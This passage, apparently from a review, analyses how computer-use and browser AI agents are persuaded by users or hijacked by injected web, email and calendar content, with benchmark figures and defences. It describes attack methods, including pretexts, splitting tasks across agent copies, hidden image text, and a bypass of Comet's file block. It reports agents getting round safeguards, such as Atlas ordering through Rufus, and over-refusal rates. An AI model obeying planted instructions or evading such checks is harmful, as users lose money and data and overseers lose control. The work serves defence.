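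Each of the 43 harmful cases has a screenshot taken on a researcher's phone, its accessibility tree, a description of the harmful outcome the attacker wants, a risk category and the safe response. The six categories cover private data, excessive permissions, disabled protections, payments, tampering with accounts and harmful posts. For payments and excessive permissions, the safe response is to ask for confirmation.

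For each case, An and colleagues prepared four single requests and sent each in a fresh conversation. Two were open, stating the harmful aim plainly, and two were concealed, presenting the same aim as something mundane, hurried or procedural. They also prepared two four-message chains per case, one open throughout and one concealed throughout, and the agent replied to every message. Each model therefore received 172 single requests and 86 chains.

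The researchers ran every test twice, once with a system prompt that only described the agent's role and once with a guardrail instruction added. The instruction told the agent to refuse operations that would violate privacy, use excessive permissions, bypass confirmation or otherwise be risky. To check whether the agents were just refusing everything, they also included 23 harmless scenarios with similar screens and operations.

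Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the messages based on aims the researchers specified, and gave a first verdict on each reply or conversation. Two researchers then reviewed every verdict without knowing which model it concerned. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.94. The results below use the human verdicts.

The attack success rate is

ASR = (1 / |U|) Σ_(u ∈ U) y(u),

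where U is the set of attacks, |U| is how many there are, and y(u) is 1 if attack u succeeded and 0 if it didn't. An attack succeeds if the agent's reply "materially advances" the harmful aim. For single requests, u is one message. For chains, u is a whole conversation with four messages from the user, and this difference matters a great deal when comparing the two.

The salience gap is

Δ_sal = ASR_low − ASR_high,

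the success rate of concealed requests minus that of open ones. A positive gap means that hiding the aim helps the attacker.

Finally, the robustness score combines attack success with over-refusal:

R = 1 − w_a · ASR − w_o · ORR, with w_a + w_o = 1.

ORR is the share of harmless scenarios that the agent refuses, and w_a and w_o are weights, which An and colleagues set to ½ each. An agent that refuses everything gets R = 50%, and so does one that never refuses and falls for every attack. To score well, an agent has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

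| Model | Single request, no guardrail | Chain, no guardrail | Single request, guardrail | Chain, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 79.1% | 37.2% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 62.8% | 14.5% | 34.9% |

The guardrail instruction worked quite well for such a simple measure. It cut the success rate of single requests by 39.5 points on Qwen, 25.6 on GPT and 9.9 on Claude. Over-refusal with the guardrail was 0% for Qwen and Claude and 2.2% for GPT. The resulting robustness scores were 81.4% for Qwen, 91.6% for GPT and 88.1% for Claude.

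Those scores use the success rates of single requests. If they used the chain rates instead and over-refusal stayed the same, the scores would be about 71% for Qwen, 78% for Claude and 81% for GPT.

The over-refusal figures also rest on only 23 scenarios. An agent that wrongly refused one harmless request in ten would still have about a 9% chance of refusing none of the 23. GPT's 2.2% doesn't match one refusal in 23, which would be 4.3%, but it would match one refusal in 46 runs.

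### Whether escalation weakens the guardrail

With the guardrail in place, the success rate for chains was about 20 percentage points higher than for single requests on all three models. An and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the guardrail's protection is "local", meaning it works for single, explicit requests and weakens elsewhere.

But chains also tended to do better without the guardrail. The part of the rise that comes from the guardrail losing its effect is the rise with the guardrail minus the rise without it, which is called a difference in differences.

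| Model | Rise from single request to chain, guardrail | Rise from single request to chain, no guardrail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.9 points | 2.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.4 points | 19.8 points | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.4 points | 22.7 points | −2.3 points |

On this measure, the guardrail lost much of its effect only on Qwen, as An and colleagues acknowledge. For Claude, the extra loss was 0.6 points, or about half of one chain. For GPT, the guardrail prevented slightly more successes per hundred attacks in chains than in single requests.

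Even Qwen's result is hard to interpret. Without the guardrail, Qwen already complied with 76.7% of single requests, so chains had little room to raise the rate. If that ceiling limited the increase without the guardrail, it also inflated the difference between the increases with and without it.

The guardrail prevented a smaller proportion of otherwise successful attacks for chains than for single requests. On Claude, it prevented 29% of them for single requests and 17% for chains. On GPT, the figures were 64% and 44%. The guardrail stopped roughly as many attacks per hundred in both settings, but many more still got through in chains. Deployers should use the percentage-point reduction to estimate how many incidents the guardrail will prevent, and the proportion to estimate how much of the problem it solves.

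An and colleagues also report that guarded chains on Claude succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for unguarded single requests, and conclude that an ordinary conversation returns the model to its undefended level. But this comparison changes both the type of attack and the defence. The natural comparison is with unguarded chains, which succeeded 53.5% of the time, so the guardrail still lowered the success rate by 9.3 percentage points.

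### Four messages are also four chances

A chain might succeed more often just because the user gets four chances or, more worryingly, because the conversation gradually weakens the agent's resistance.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. With the guarded single-request rates, this gives 84% for Qwen, 66% for Claude and 47% for GPT. The chains succeeded only 58%, 44% and 35% of the time. Extra chances alone could therefore produce a larger rise than An and colleagues observed, so the observed rise doesn't show that dialogue history weakens the model.

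It doesn't show the opposite either, because the comparison is imperfect in a few ways:

- The attempts may not be independent. If Claude always gave in on the same quarter of the cases and never on the others, four attempts would do no better than one, and the right figure would be 24% instead of 66%. The truth is probably somewhere in between.
- The messages in a chain aren't four attempts at the same thing. The early ones may ask for very little. If only the last message could succeed, then 44% against 24% would be good evidence that the earlier conversation made a difference.
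- The judge read each chain as a whole, and may have counted several small pieces of help as a success when none would have counted alone.
- In a chain, the agent can see its own earlier replies. Having refused once, it might find it easier to refuse again, which would make a chain worth less to the attacker than four fresh attempts.

The AXIS data could settle the first of these. Each case has four single requests, so one could count the cases in which at least one succeeded instead of assuming independence. The judge also recorded the first unsafe reply in each chain, which would help with the second. The published results give only overall rates.

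*MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a problem with chatbot attacks similar to the one with AXIS. When one multi-turn attack beats another, the cause may be better messages, better decisions about what to do next, or more attempts.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful aims, counting one attempt per attack, and found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses in chat models. However, a separate method generated the single prompts, so the conversations could have done better partly because they were better worded. A cleaner test would send the same final message after an escalating conversation and after an unrelated one of the same length.

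Whatever the explanation, the chain rate may be the more useful number for someone deploying an agent, since real users can send more than one message. An and colleagues say that chains measure "cumulative exposure" while single requests measure isolated compliance. But the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. If users succeed by trying repeatedly, limiting how often they can retry after a refusal should help. If the conversation itself weakens the agent's resistance, judging each risky action afresh may work better, which is close to what An and colleagues recommend.

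### Whether hiding the aim helps

The other main claim from AXIS is that concealed requests do better than open ones once the guardrail is in place.

| Model | Concealed, no guardrail | Open, no guardrail | Gap | Concealed, guardrail | Open, guardrail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.9% | 75.6% | +2.3 | 41.9% | 32.6% | +9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.4% | 36.0% | −4.6 | 25.6% | 22.1% | +3.5 |
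| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.4% | 41.9% | −3.5 | 16.3% | 12.8% | +3.5 |

An and colleagues suggest that the guardrail works mainly when the user names the harm. This is plausible, because an instruction to refuse privacy violations is easier to apply to a request that openly describes one.

The gaps are small, though. There were 86 concealed and 86 open requests, so a gap of 3.5 points is a difference of three requests. If the requests were independent, the standard error of each guarded gap (roughly, the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be 5 to 7 points. Even Qwen's gap of eight requests, or about 9 points, isn't far outside that range. The gap changed sign only for Claude and GPT, because Qwen's was already positive.

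The change in the gap is more interesting than its sign. Adding the guardrail moved the gap in favour of concealed requests by 7.0 points on Qwen, 8.1 on Claude and 7.0 on GPT. This consistency is some evidence for the claim, but all three models received the same 172 messages, so a few unusual ones could have moved every gap in the same direction.

The guardrail also helped a lot against concealed requests, cutting their success rate from 38.4% to 16.3% on GPT. If the effect is real, the guardrail helped only somewhat more against open requests than against concealed ones.

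AXIS also can't show which tactic works best, because its results group all concealed requests together, including hurried and procedural ones. An and colleagues add that open requests also tend to be direct and specific, so they don't claim to have isolated the effect of openness. The published chain results combine open and concealed chains, so they don't show whether gradual escalation works better when the user hides the aim.

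### Agreeing to harm and doing it

An and colleagues scored the agent's reply to a screenshot and did not check whether it then carried out the action, such as moving money or changing a setting. An agent that agreed to a harmful transfer might have failed to find the right button or stopped when a warning appeared. CUAHarm's results suggest that difficulty operating the screen can matter a lot, since GPT-4o completed 57.7% of harmful tasks by typing commands but only 11.5% through the screen.

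On the other hand, a fixed attacker wrote the messages, and a person who studied each refusal could probably do better. An and colleagues therefore say that their rates should "be read as lower bounds". That is fair for how often a determined user could get these agents to agree to harm, but not necessarily for how often the agents would complete it, because some would agree and then fail.

The main advantage of a persuasive user is the ability to learn from each reply, which both studies leave mostly untested. CUAHarm allows the user only one message. AXIS includes follow-up messages, but no attacker adapts them to the agent's replies.

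### A real campaign

Real attackers have used such tactics on an agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025, named it GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it.

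Claude Code is a coding agent that works mainly by writing code and running commands, although the operators also connected it to browser automation tools. The case is therefore evidence about how users persuade agents, but only indirect evidence about agents that operate computer screens.

The operators misrepresented their purpose. Anthropic writes in its full report that they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, and in a shorter account that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Either way, they combined a claim of authority with a procedural pretext. The choice was shrewd because authorized security testers do ask agents to probe systems for weaknesses.

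The operators also divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. This resembles an escalation chain, but in AXIS one agent sees the entire conversation. GTG-1002's software instead gave tasks to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the overall attack itself, so the copies doing the work lacked the wider malicious context. An agent that could see all the steps together would have had a better chance of recognising the attack.

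Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that it banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. By then, the persuasion had worked long enough for Claude to do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve major steps. Claude also made the operators' work harder by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing login details that didn't work.

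The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, whose product the group used. The company describes the pretext but doesn't report how often Claude refused or how many versions the operators tried, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those from AXIS. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed the claim that the automation was unprecedented. Their dispute concerns the campaign's novelty and autonomy, which matter less here than how the operators got Claude to cooperate.

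Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

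## How injected content takes over an agent's task

An outsider's planted text must get through six stages to make the shop owner's agent pay the wrong account, and it can be stopped at any of them.

| Stage | In the invoice task | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | A fraudster sends the shop an email containing an instruction for the agent | Spam filters, moderation, limits on who can write to the page or inbox |
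| Display | The email appears in the inbox that the agent has to search | Keeping the agent to a list of trusted pages and contacts |
| Reading | The instruction enters the model's input | Hiding untrusted parts of the screen, or a filter that detects the instruction |
| Treatment | The model takes it for an order, or for a step that the task needs | Training, and a precise request from the user |
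| Action | The agent uses the owner's login to fill in the payment form | Confirmation, blocked sites, narrower permissions |
| Effect | The money leaves the account | Payment limits, blocks on outgoing data, backups |

An attack's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. Published tests start and end at different stages, so their success rates measure different parts of this product.

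### Where an outsider can write

Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied pop-up attacks on computer-use agents. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, object that the attacks needed inside knowledge of the interface to succeed often, and that the study counted clicks on the pop-up but didn't track what happened next. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, consider pop-up attackers unrealistically powerful, because outsiders usually can't put a pop-up on someone else's website.

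Researchers have since given the attacker less control and traced attacks through to deleted files and stolen data. The attacker in RedTeamCUA can add text only where a site accepts it, such as in a forum comment, chat message or shared file. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) similarly limits the attacker to posts, emails, listings and reviews. It also assumes that the user has listed trusted websites and contacts, and that no attacker has compromised them.

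Cao and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't need to breach anything either, since anyone can run a shop page or send an email. But about 77% of their test cases use pop-up advertisements on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. A real attacker would have to get the advertisement past the site's controls, so those cases are less realistic than the ones that use email or chat.

Restricting who can write works well for a company wiki but badly for an inbox. A shop that accepted email only from known contacts would be safer but would lose new customers.

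The injected text then has to appear on a screen the agent sees during its task. Cao and colleagues placed it in either the agent's first screenshot or a later one, for example in the first or last email of an inbox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the text appeared later, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it appeared in the first screenshot.

### Page code and pixels

Some agents read text as well as, or instead of, an image of the screen. That text may come from the accessibility tree or from the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page. The table shows which carriers can deliver an instruction to each kind of agent, whether or not the agent obeys it.

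| Carrier | Who can place it | Reaches agents that read page code? | Reaches agents that read pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | The site's owner, or an advertiser if the site allows it | Yes, if the words are in the code | Yes |
| Text inside an image | Anyone who can post a picture | Not unless software extracts the words | Yes, including words too faint for people to notice |
| Hidden page text | The site's owner, or the sender of a formatted email | Yes, unless the software strips it out | No |
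| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Yes, including hidden parts | Visible parts only |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who knows the address | Yes, including text far below the meeting details | Once the text scrolls into view |
| Chat message | A contact, or a member of the same channel | Yes | Yes |

Cao and colleagues point out that attacks hidden in HTML fail against agents that see only screenshots. They put their planted text both on the screen and in the code so that it would reach agents that read either one.

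An image can contain commands that an agent follows, yet give a person looking at it no reason to be suspicious. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, a browser company, had hidden commands in images, and that Perplexity's Comet browser followed them when the user took a screenshot. Chaikin and Sahib describe the finding for Brave in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read hidden page elements, while Brave, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Firefox and Comet did not. But all seven read parts of the page outside the visible area, so an attacker could keep injected text out of the user's view by putting it far down the page.

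Liao and colleagues found that giving agents the accessibility tree could lower the attack success rate compared with giving them screenshots, but it could also make the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. The attack success rate may therefore have fallen partly because the agents were less capable.

### Pop-ups, chats and emails in VPI-Bench

VPI-Bench has 306 test cases on copies of five platforms. In each case, a user makes a harmless request and nobody supervises the agent. The attacker doesn't know the request or how the agent works. The planted tasks include deleting files, sending messages and uploading private documents, and about 72% of them need access to the computer outside the browser.

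Cao and colleagues recorded whether the agent attempted the planted task and whether it succeeded in completing it. Three language models judged each run, and their majority verdict matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion. The table gives completion rates, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon (pop-up) | Booking.com (pop-up) | BBC News (pop-up) | Messenger (chat) | Email |
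|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

With access to the whole computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly resisted pop-ups but carried out about half of the tasks planted in chats and emails. It explicitly recognised 64.4% of the attacks on Booking.com, but both Claude models recognised fewer than 16% of those in email. This makes sense, because genuine requests often arrive by chat or email and seldom through a pop-up on a news site.

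The browser agents were most vulnerable to pop-ups. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training and extra defences for its whole-computer agents' lower rates. That may be right, but the two groups faced different cases, and only the browser agents also read the page's code. The chat results also come from few cases. The percentages imply 13 Messenger cases for whole-computer agents and 10 for browser agents, so 51.3% corresponds to 20 successes in 39 runs.

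### Making the harmful step look necessary

A planted instruction works better when it seems to belong to the task, because the agent has less reason to treat it as unusual. In one VPI-Bench comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted email task in 96.7% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary.

Seip and colleagues sorted their attacks into three levels by how closely they depend on the user's task. At the first level, the agent can do its task, such as upvoting a post, without reading the planted text. At the second, the attacker mixes a harmful step into instructions the agent needs, such as those for installing software. At the third, the attacker replaces a value, for example by sending an email from an address that closely resembles a colleague's.

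| Level | Cases | Success on Qwen3.8-27B | Success on GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't require the planted text | 42 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| The harmful step is mixed into needed instructions | 65 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| The attacker replaces a needed value | 78 | 43.6% | 38.5% |

These results are for ordinary agents without the protection that Seip and colleagues propose. The Qwen figures count a case as a success if any of three runs succeeded, while the GPT figures come from one run per case. The gap between levels is large on both models, but the levels also differ in their websites and harmful goals, so closeness to the task may not explain all of it.

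A replaced value, like the forged invoice, may contain no instruction for the agent to ignore. Seip and colleagues gave ten hard cases from several levels to newer models through Anthropic's computer-use interface, with its safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every user task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on two, both times by emailing a sales report to an impostor. Ten cases are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, since an agent that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

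Users can help by making specific requests, which Liao and colleagues found lowered the attack success rate compared with vague ones. For example, an owner who includes the printing firm's account number in the request leaves less information for a fraudster to supply.

### From a web page to the operating system

RedTeamCUA tests attacks that start on a website and harm the user's own computer. Liao and colleagues combined 9 ordinary tasks, such as installing a program with help from a forum, with 24 harmful goals, such as deleting a file or stopping a service. Each of the 216 pairs has four versions, making 864 cases. The versions differ in how specific the user's request is and whether the attacker writes in ordinary language or code.

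The planted text presents the harmful step as a required first step, then continues with genuine instructions. Liao and colleagues chose tasks that fit the planted text, so these are high-risk cases. In the main test, their software also took the agent straight to the page with the attack, skipping the display stage.

An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64.4% and completed it in 42.9%. OpenAI's Operator completed it in 7.6% of cases, but in 30.9% when the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, so most of Operator's protection depended on the user paying attention.

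Many attempts failed because the agents weren't capable enough. No agent managed to steal a file through the forum or the shared drive, although GPT-4o attempted it in 88.3% of the forum cases. Stealing a file takes several steps, while deleting one may take a single command. Attacks succeeded most often on the chat platform, perhaps because agents trust direct messages more than forum comments and because sending files is normal in a chat.

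Liao and colleagues then ran 50 of the cases with the highest success rates from the beginning, so that the agents had to find the page themselves. They inspected each run to see where the attack ended.

| Agent | Didn't reach the text | Ignored it | Recognised the attack | Stopped at a safety or permission check | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 0 | 33 | 2 | 5 of 50 |
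| Operator, everything approved | 11 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped 22 attacks because it got lost or failed to finish the harmful task. Opus 4.5 was better at navigating and at finishing tasks, so it did more harm. Opus 4.6 always reached the injected text, recognised the attack in half the cases and carried it out in the other half. It avoided harm by recognising attacks rather than by failing at the task, which is an improvement. The 50% rate applies only to attacks that Liao and colleagues had picked because they had worked on earlier agents, so it is a poor estimate for the average attack.

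On the same 50 cases, the best version of either detection tool, LlamaFirewall or PromptArmor, caught only 30% of the planted instructions. A system prompt telling the agent to look for injections left the attack success rate near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator with everything approved.

### Attacks over several steps

An outsider can also spread the attack over several pieces of content that each seem harmless alone. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that does this and revises its approach after seeing how the agent responds. The attacker had up to three attempts per case.

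The attack succeeded against Qwen3.5-Plus in 16 of 24 screen-based cases from RedTeamCUA's forum (66.67%). The strongest earlier method succeeded in 9. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the attack succeeded in 4 (16.67%).

Rong and colleagues also tested 576 cases in which agents used software tools instead of a screen. The multi-step attacks succeeded in 17.2% to 32.1% of cases across four models, while a single direct instruction never worked. This suggests that a test containing only direct instructions can make an agent look much safer than it is.

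But the high success rates depend on the attacker knowing the user's task and seeing how the agent reacts. When Rong and colleagues changed the user's goal and made the attacker reuse strategies it had already learned, success fell to 3.65%. When they assigned user tasks at random, it was 2.78%. The second test is closer to the situation of an outsider who plants text without knowing the user's request. The attacker also couldn't see the agent's behaviour in these tests, so unpredictable tasks may not explain the whole drop.

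Claude Sonnet 5.5's resistance to injections also kept it from finishing many of the users' tasks. Anthropic's service checked each new screenshot and refused to continue if it detected an injection. The agent completed only 41.67% of the tasks overall, and none when the attack was obvious. An outsider who only wanted to stop the agent from working could therefore have succeeded by planting an obvious injection.

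### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

Seip and colleagues propose keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Their agent, SA-CUA, uses two models, following a design that Willison proposed in 2023. It works like this:

1. The software starts with the whole screen covered. It uses rules based on the accessibility tree to uncover only what the site's operator or the application controls, such as menus and labels.
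2. The planning model sees the partly covered screenshot and chooses actions. The software blocks it from clicking or typing in covered regions.
3. When the planner needs a covered value, it asks a second model, which sees the whole screen but can't act. That model has to answer in a fixed form, such as a date or an email address, and the planner receives only a placeholder.
4. Before the planner can read or use the value, a separate check compares it with something trusted, such as the user's request or contact book. The value itself can't influence what the check expects.

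In the invoice task, an account number in an email would pass only if it matched a trusted record. This would stop both forged invoices and planted instructions, but also genuine first payments to new suppliers.

No attack succeeded on SA-CUA in the 185 cases with either planning model. On the second-level cases, it completed 86.2% of user tasks with Qwen and 81.5% with GPT, compared with 95.4% and 98.5% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that writes its whole plan before looking at the screen, also blocked every attack but completed only 18.5% and 27.7%.

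SA-CUA made the agents worse at ordinary work. On 36 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, it completed 30.6% with Qwen and 38.9% with GPT, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agents. It hid well over half of the content that it could safely have shown. The protection also depends on the trusted list, and Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a reference although outsiders can write there. They don't claim that SA-CUA prevents the agent from revealing private information.

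### What the agent's access adds

Once an agent obeys an injection, the damage depends on what it can read and where it can send data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how the risks combine. An injection alone can put false information into the chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can steal the chat history. If the agent can fetch private data as well, the attacker can steal that too.

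Browsers normally prevent this kind of theft through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading a page from another, even when one is embedded inside the other. A browser agent may be able to read and type in both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

Researchers demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode. The user visited a malicious page with a second site embedded in it and asked for a summary. The agent included the embedded site's content in the summary and entered that content into the attacker's form. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also read embedded content from other sites, so a successful injection could do the same in those browsers and extensions.

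Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report. Anthropic hadn't replied when the paper came out. OpenAI declined the report because Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't have a full end-to-end injection attack. They had deliberately not tried to develop sophisticated injections because they were studying what happens after one succeeds.

### A calendar invitation for Comet

The security company Zenity (2026) announced attacks on Comet on 3 March. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the attack only required the user to ask Comet to handle a meeting invitation. The visible part of the invitation contained ordinary details. Far below them, Zenity had added instructions in a format that imitated Comet's internal reminders, and a fake button that matched the way Comet represents page elements.

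In one demonstration, the agent opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents out in a web address. In another, it took stored passwords from a 1Password account that the user was already signed in to. It could also change the account's password and lock the user out. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

Zenity reported the problems to Perplexity and 1Password in October and November 2025. Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, and put the block in the browser's code so the model couldn't override it. Zenity got around the block by writing the file address differently, and Perplexity issued a second fix in February 2026. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports two such bypasses in total.

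1Password added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before filling in passwords. Perplexity lets users block sensitive sites. Users have to enable all of these protections themselves, so anyone who keeps the default settings remains more exposed. The fixes limit what a planted instruction can achieve, but none of them stops Comet from obeying it.

### Atlas and Claude in Chrome

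In August 2026, Zenity published attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a user who asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. A planted comment sends the agent to a malicious page, and the agent then opens the user's WhatsApp account and sends phishing messages to every contact.

In a second scenario, Atlas added goods to the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A safeguard stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Rufus complied, even though it had not received an injected prompt itself.

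The attack on Claude in Chrome began with hidden text in an email. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent ran the attacker's code, which copied the inbox and shared the user's Google Drive. Zenity says this worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as unpatched and reported that Anthropic had classified the reports it received as "informative", but Gulf News quoted OpenAI as saying it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to browsing in the ChatGPT app. Neither article shows whether those updates stop Zenity's attacks. OpenAI had already planned to close Atlas on 9 August. It had been using automated attackers to find and patch injections since at least December 2025, as its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025)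 describes.

Zenity also reports getting Gemini in Chrome and Edge to damage or take control of programs on the user's own computer. It says it told Google and Microsoft but doesn't mention any fixes.

These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible on products people use. They don't show how often the attacks work, because Zenity doesn't publish how many attempts it made. Zenity also has a financial interest in reporting such attacks, since it sells protection for AI agents, but Perplexity's repeated repairs are good evidence that the problems in Comet were real.

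### Injections in the wild

The researchers staged all of these attacks, and there is much less evidence about real attackers. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl in which Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one per 78,000.

So people are planting instructions on the open web. But the count doesn't show how many of them were harmful, how many an agent read, or whether any agent obeyed. It also can't give the risk per task, because agents don't visit web addresses at random.

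A crawl of the web also misses private emails, calendar invitations and chats. Attackers can send these to a chosen target, and several of the most damaging demonstrations used them. Nobody therefore knows how many people have lost money or data to a computer-use agent hijacked by injected content. Few incidents are recorded, perhaps partly because they are hard to notice. In Zenity's Comet demonstration, for example, the agent still returned the result the user expected.

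## Why a safeguard against one attacker can fail against the other

When a user tries to persuade an agent, the agent has to judge whether the requested act is acceptable, but when it reads injected content, it has to judge whether anyone with authority asked for the act. An agent that gets better at one judgement may not get better at the other.

### One payment, two frauds

Suppose the shop owes its printing firm £2,000, and the agent runs on a shared office computer that stays logged in to the shop's mailbox and bank. In the first fraud, the firm's invoice is genuine, but an employee tells the agent that the firm has changed banks, gives it his own account number and says the owner has approved the change. In the second, the owner asks the agent to pay the invoice, but a fraudster has emailed her a forged copy with a different account number, which is the fraudster's. Either way, the agent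 enters the printing firm's name, £2,000 and the wrong account number, and clicks "Pay".

An agent that judges whether an act is acceptable has some chance against the employee, because a sudden change of bank details is suspicious and the genuine invoice still shows the old number. The same judgement doesn't help against the forged invoice, because there is nothing wrong with an owner paying her printer.

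Checking who requested an act can expose the forged invoice, but only if the agent considers the account number as well as the payment, because the owner asked for the payment but never chose the number. The employee typed his number into the chat, so an agent that relies on role labels will treat it as the user's. He is allowed to use the agent but not to redirect the shop's money, and the label "user" doesn't distinguish between the two permissions.

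The agent could catch both frauds by comparing the number with the one the shop paid last time, using a record the employee can't edit. This works because, unlike most safeguards in current products, it doesn't depend on who is lying.

### Refusals and guardrail instructions

Refusal training is the main safeguard that assumes the user may be malicious. Developers train the model on harmful requests until it reliably declines them. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks, such as buying illicit goods, on an internal test that placed the harmful request either at the start of a conversation or partway through.

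A persistent user could probably have done better than 3%. In a separate test on chat questions, Operator scored 0.66 out of 1 for safety when OpenAI measured it against the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each question.

Refusal training can also make an agent less useful. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious, and it wrongly refused 45% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's underlying model with o3 Operator, which is based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). The new model refused all the illicit tasks in the same agentic test, and over-refusal on agentic tasks fell from 30% to 13%. So developers can sometimes reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal at once.

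None of this helps with the forged invoice, because the owner's request is harmless. Refusal training can stop an injection only if the injected instruction is plainly harmful, such as one to send phishing messages to every contact.

Operator is meant to refuse all banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and it did so 94% of the time in a test with synthetic examples. Refusing would stop both frauds, because the agent doesn't have to work out who is lying, but it would also stop genuine payments.

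A guardrail instruction takes fewer resources than training and is easier to change, and the general one in AXIS stopped some harmful requests. A general rule against risky operations won't help the agent recognize a false account number, but a specific rule might. The owner could list her suppliers' account numbers in the system prompt and tell the agent to pay no others. That would cover both frauds, but she would have to update the list whenever a supplier actually changes banks.

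The model still has to follow the rule, however, and OpenAI's early tests suggest that prompting alone is a weak defence against injected content. Without any safeguards, Operator's model followed planted instructions in 62% of test scenarios. Prompting reduced this to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%. There were only 31 scenarios, all of which had worked on some older version of the model, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often a typical attack would succeed. OpenAI reported a rate of 20% for o3 Operator, an improvement of about one scenario.

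### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers have several ways to train models to rank instructions. Seip and colleagues mention one, SecAlign, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same input, one secure and one insecure. If an email contains a planted command, for example, the secure response continues the user's task and the insecure one follows the planted command.

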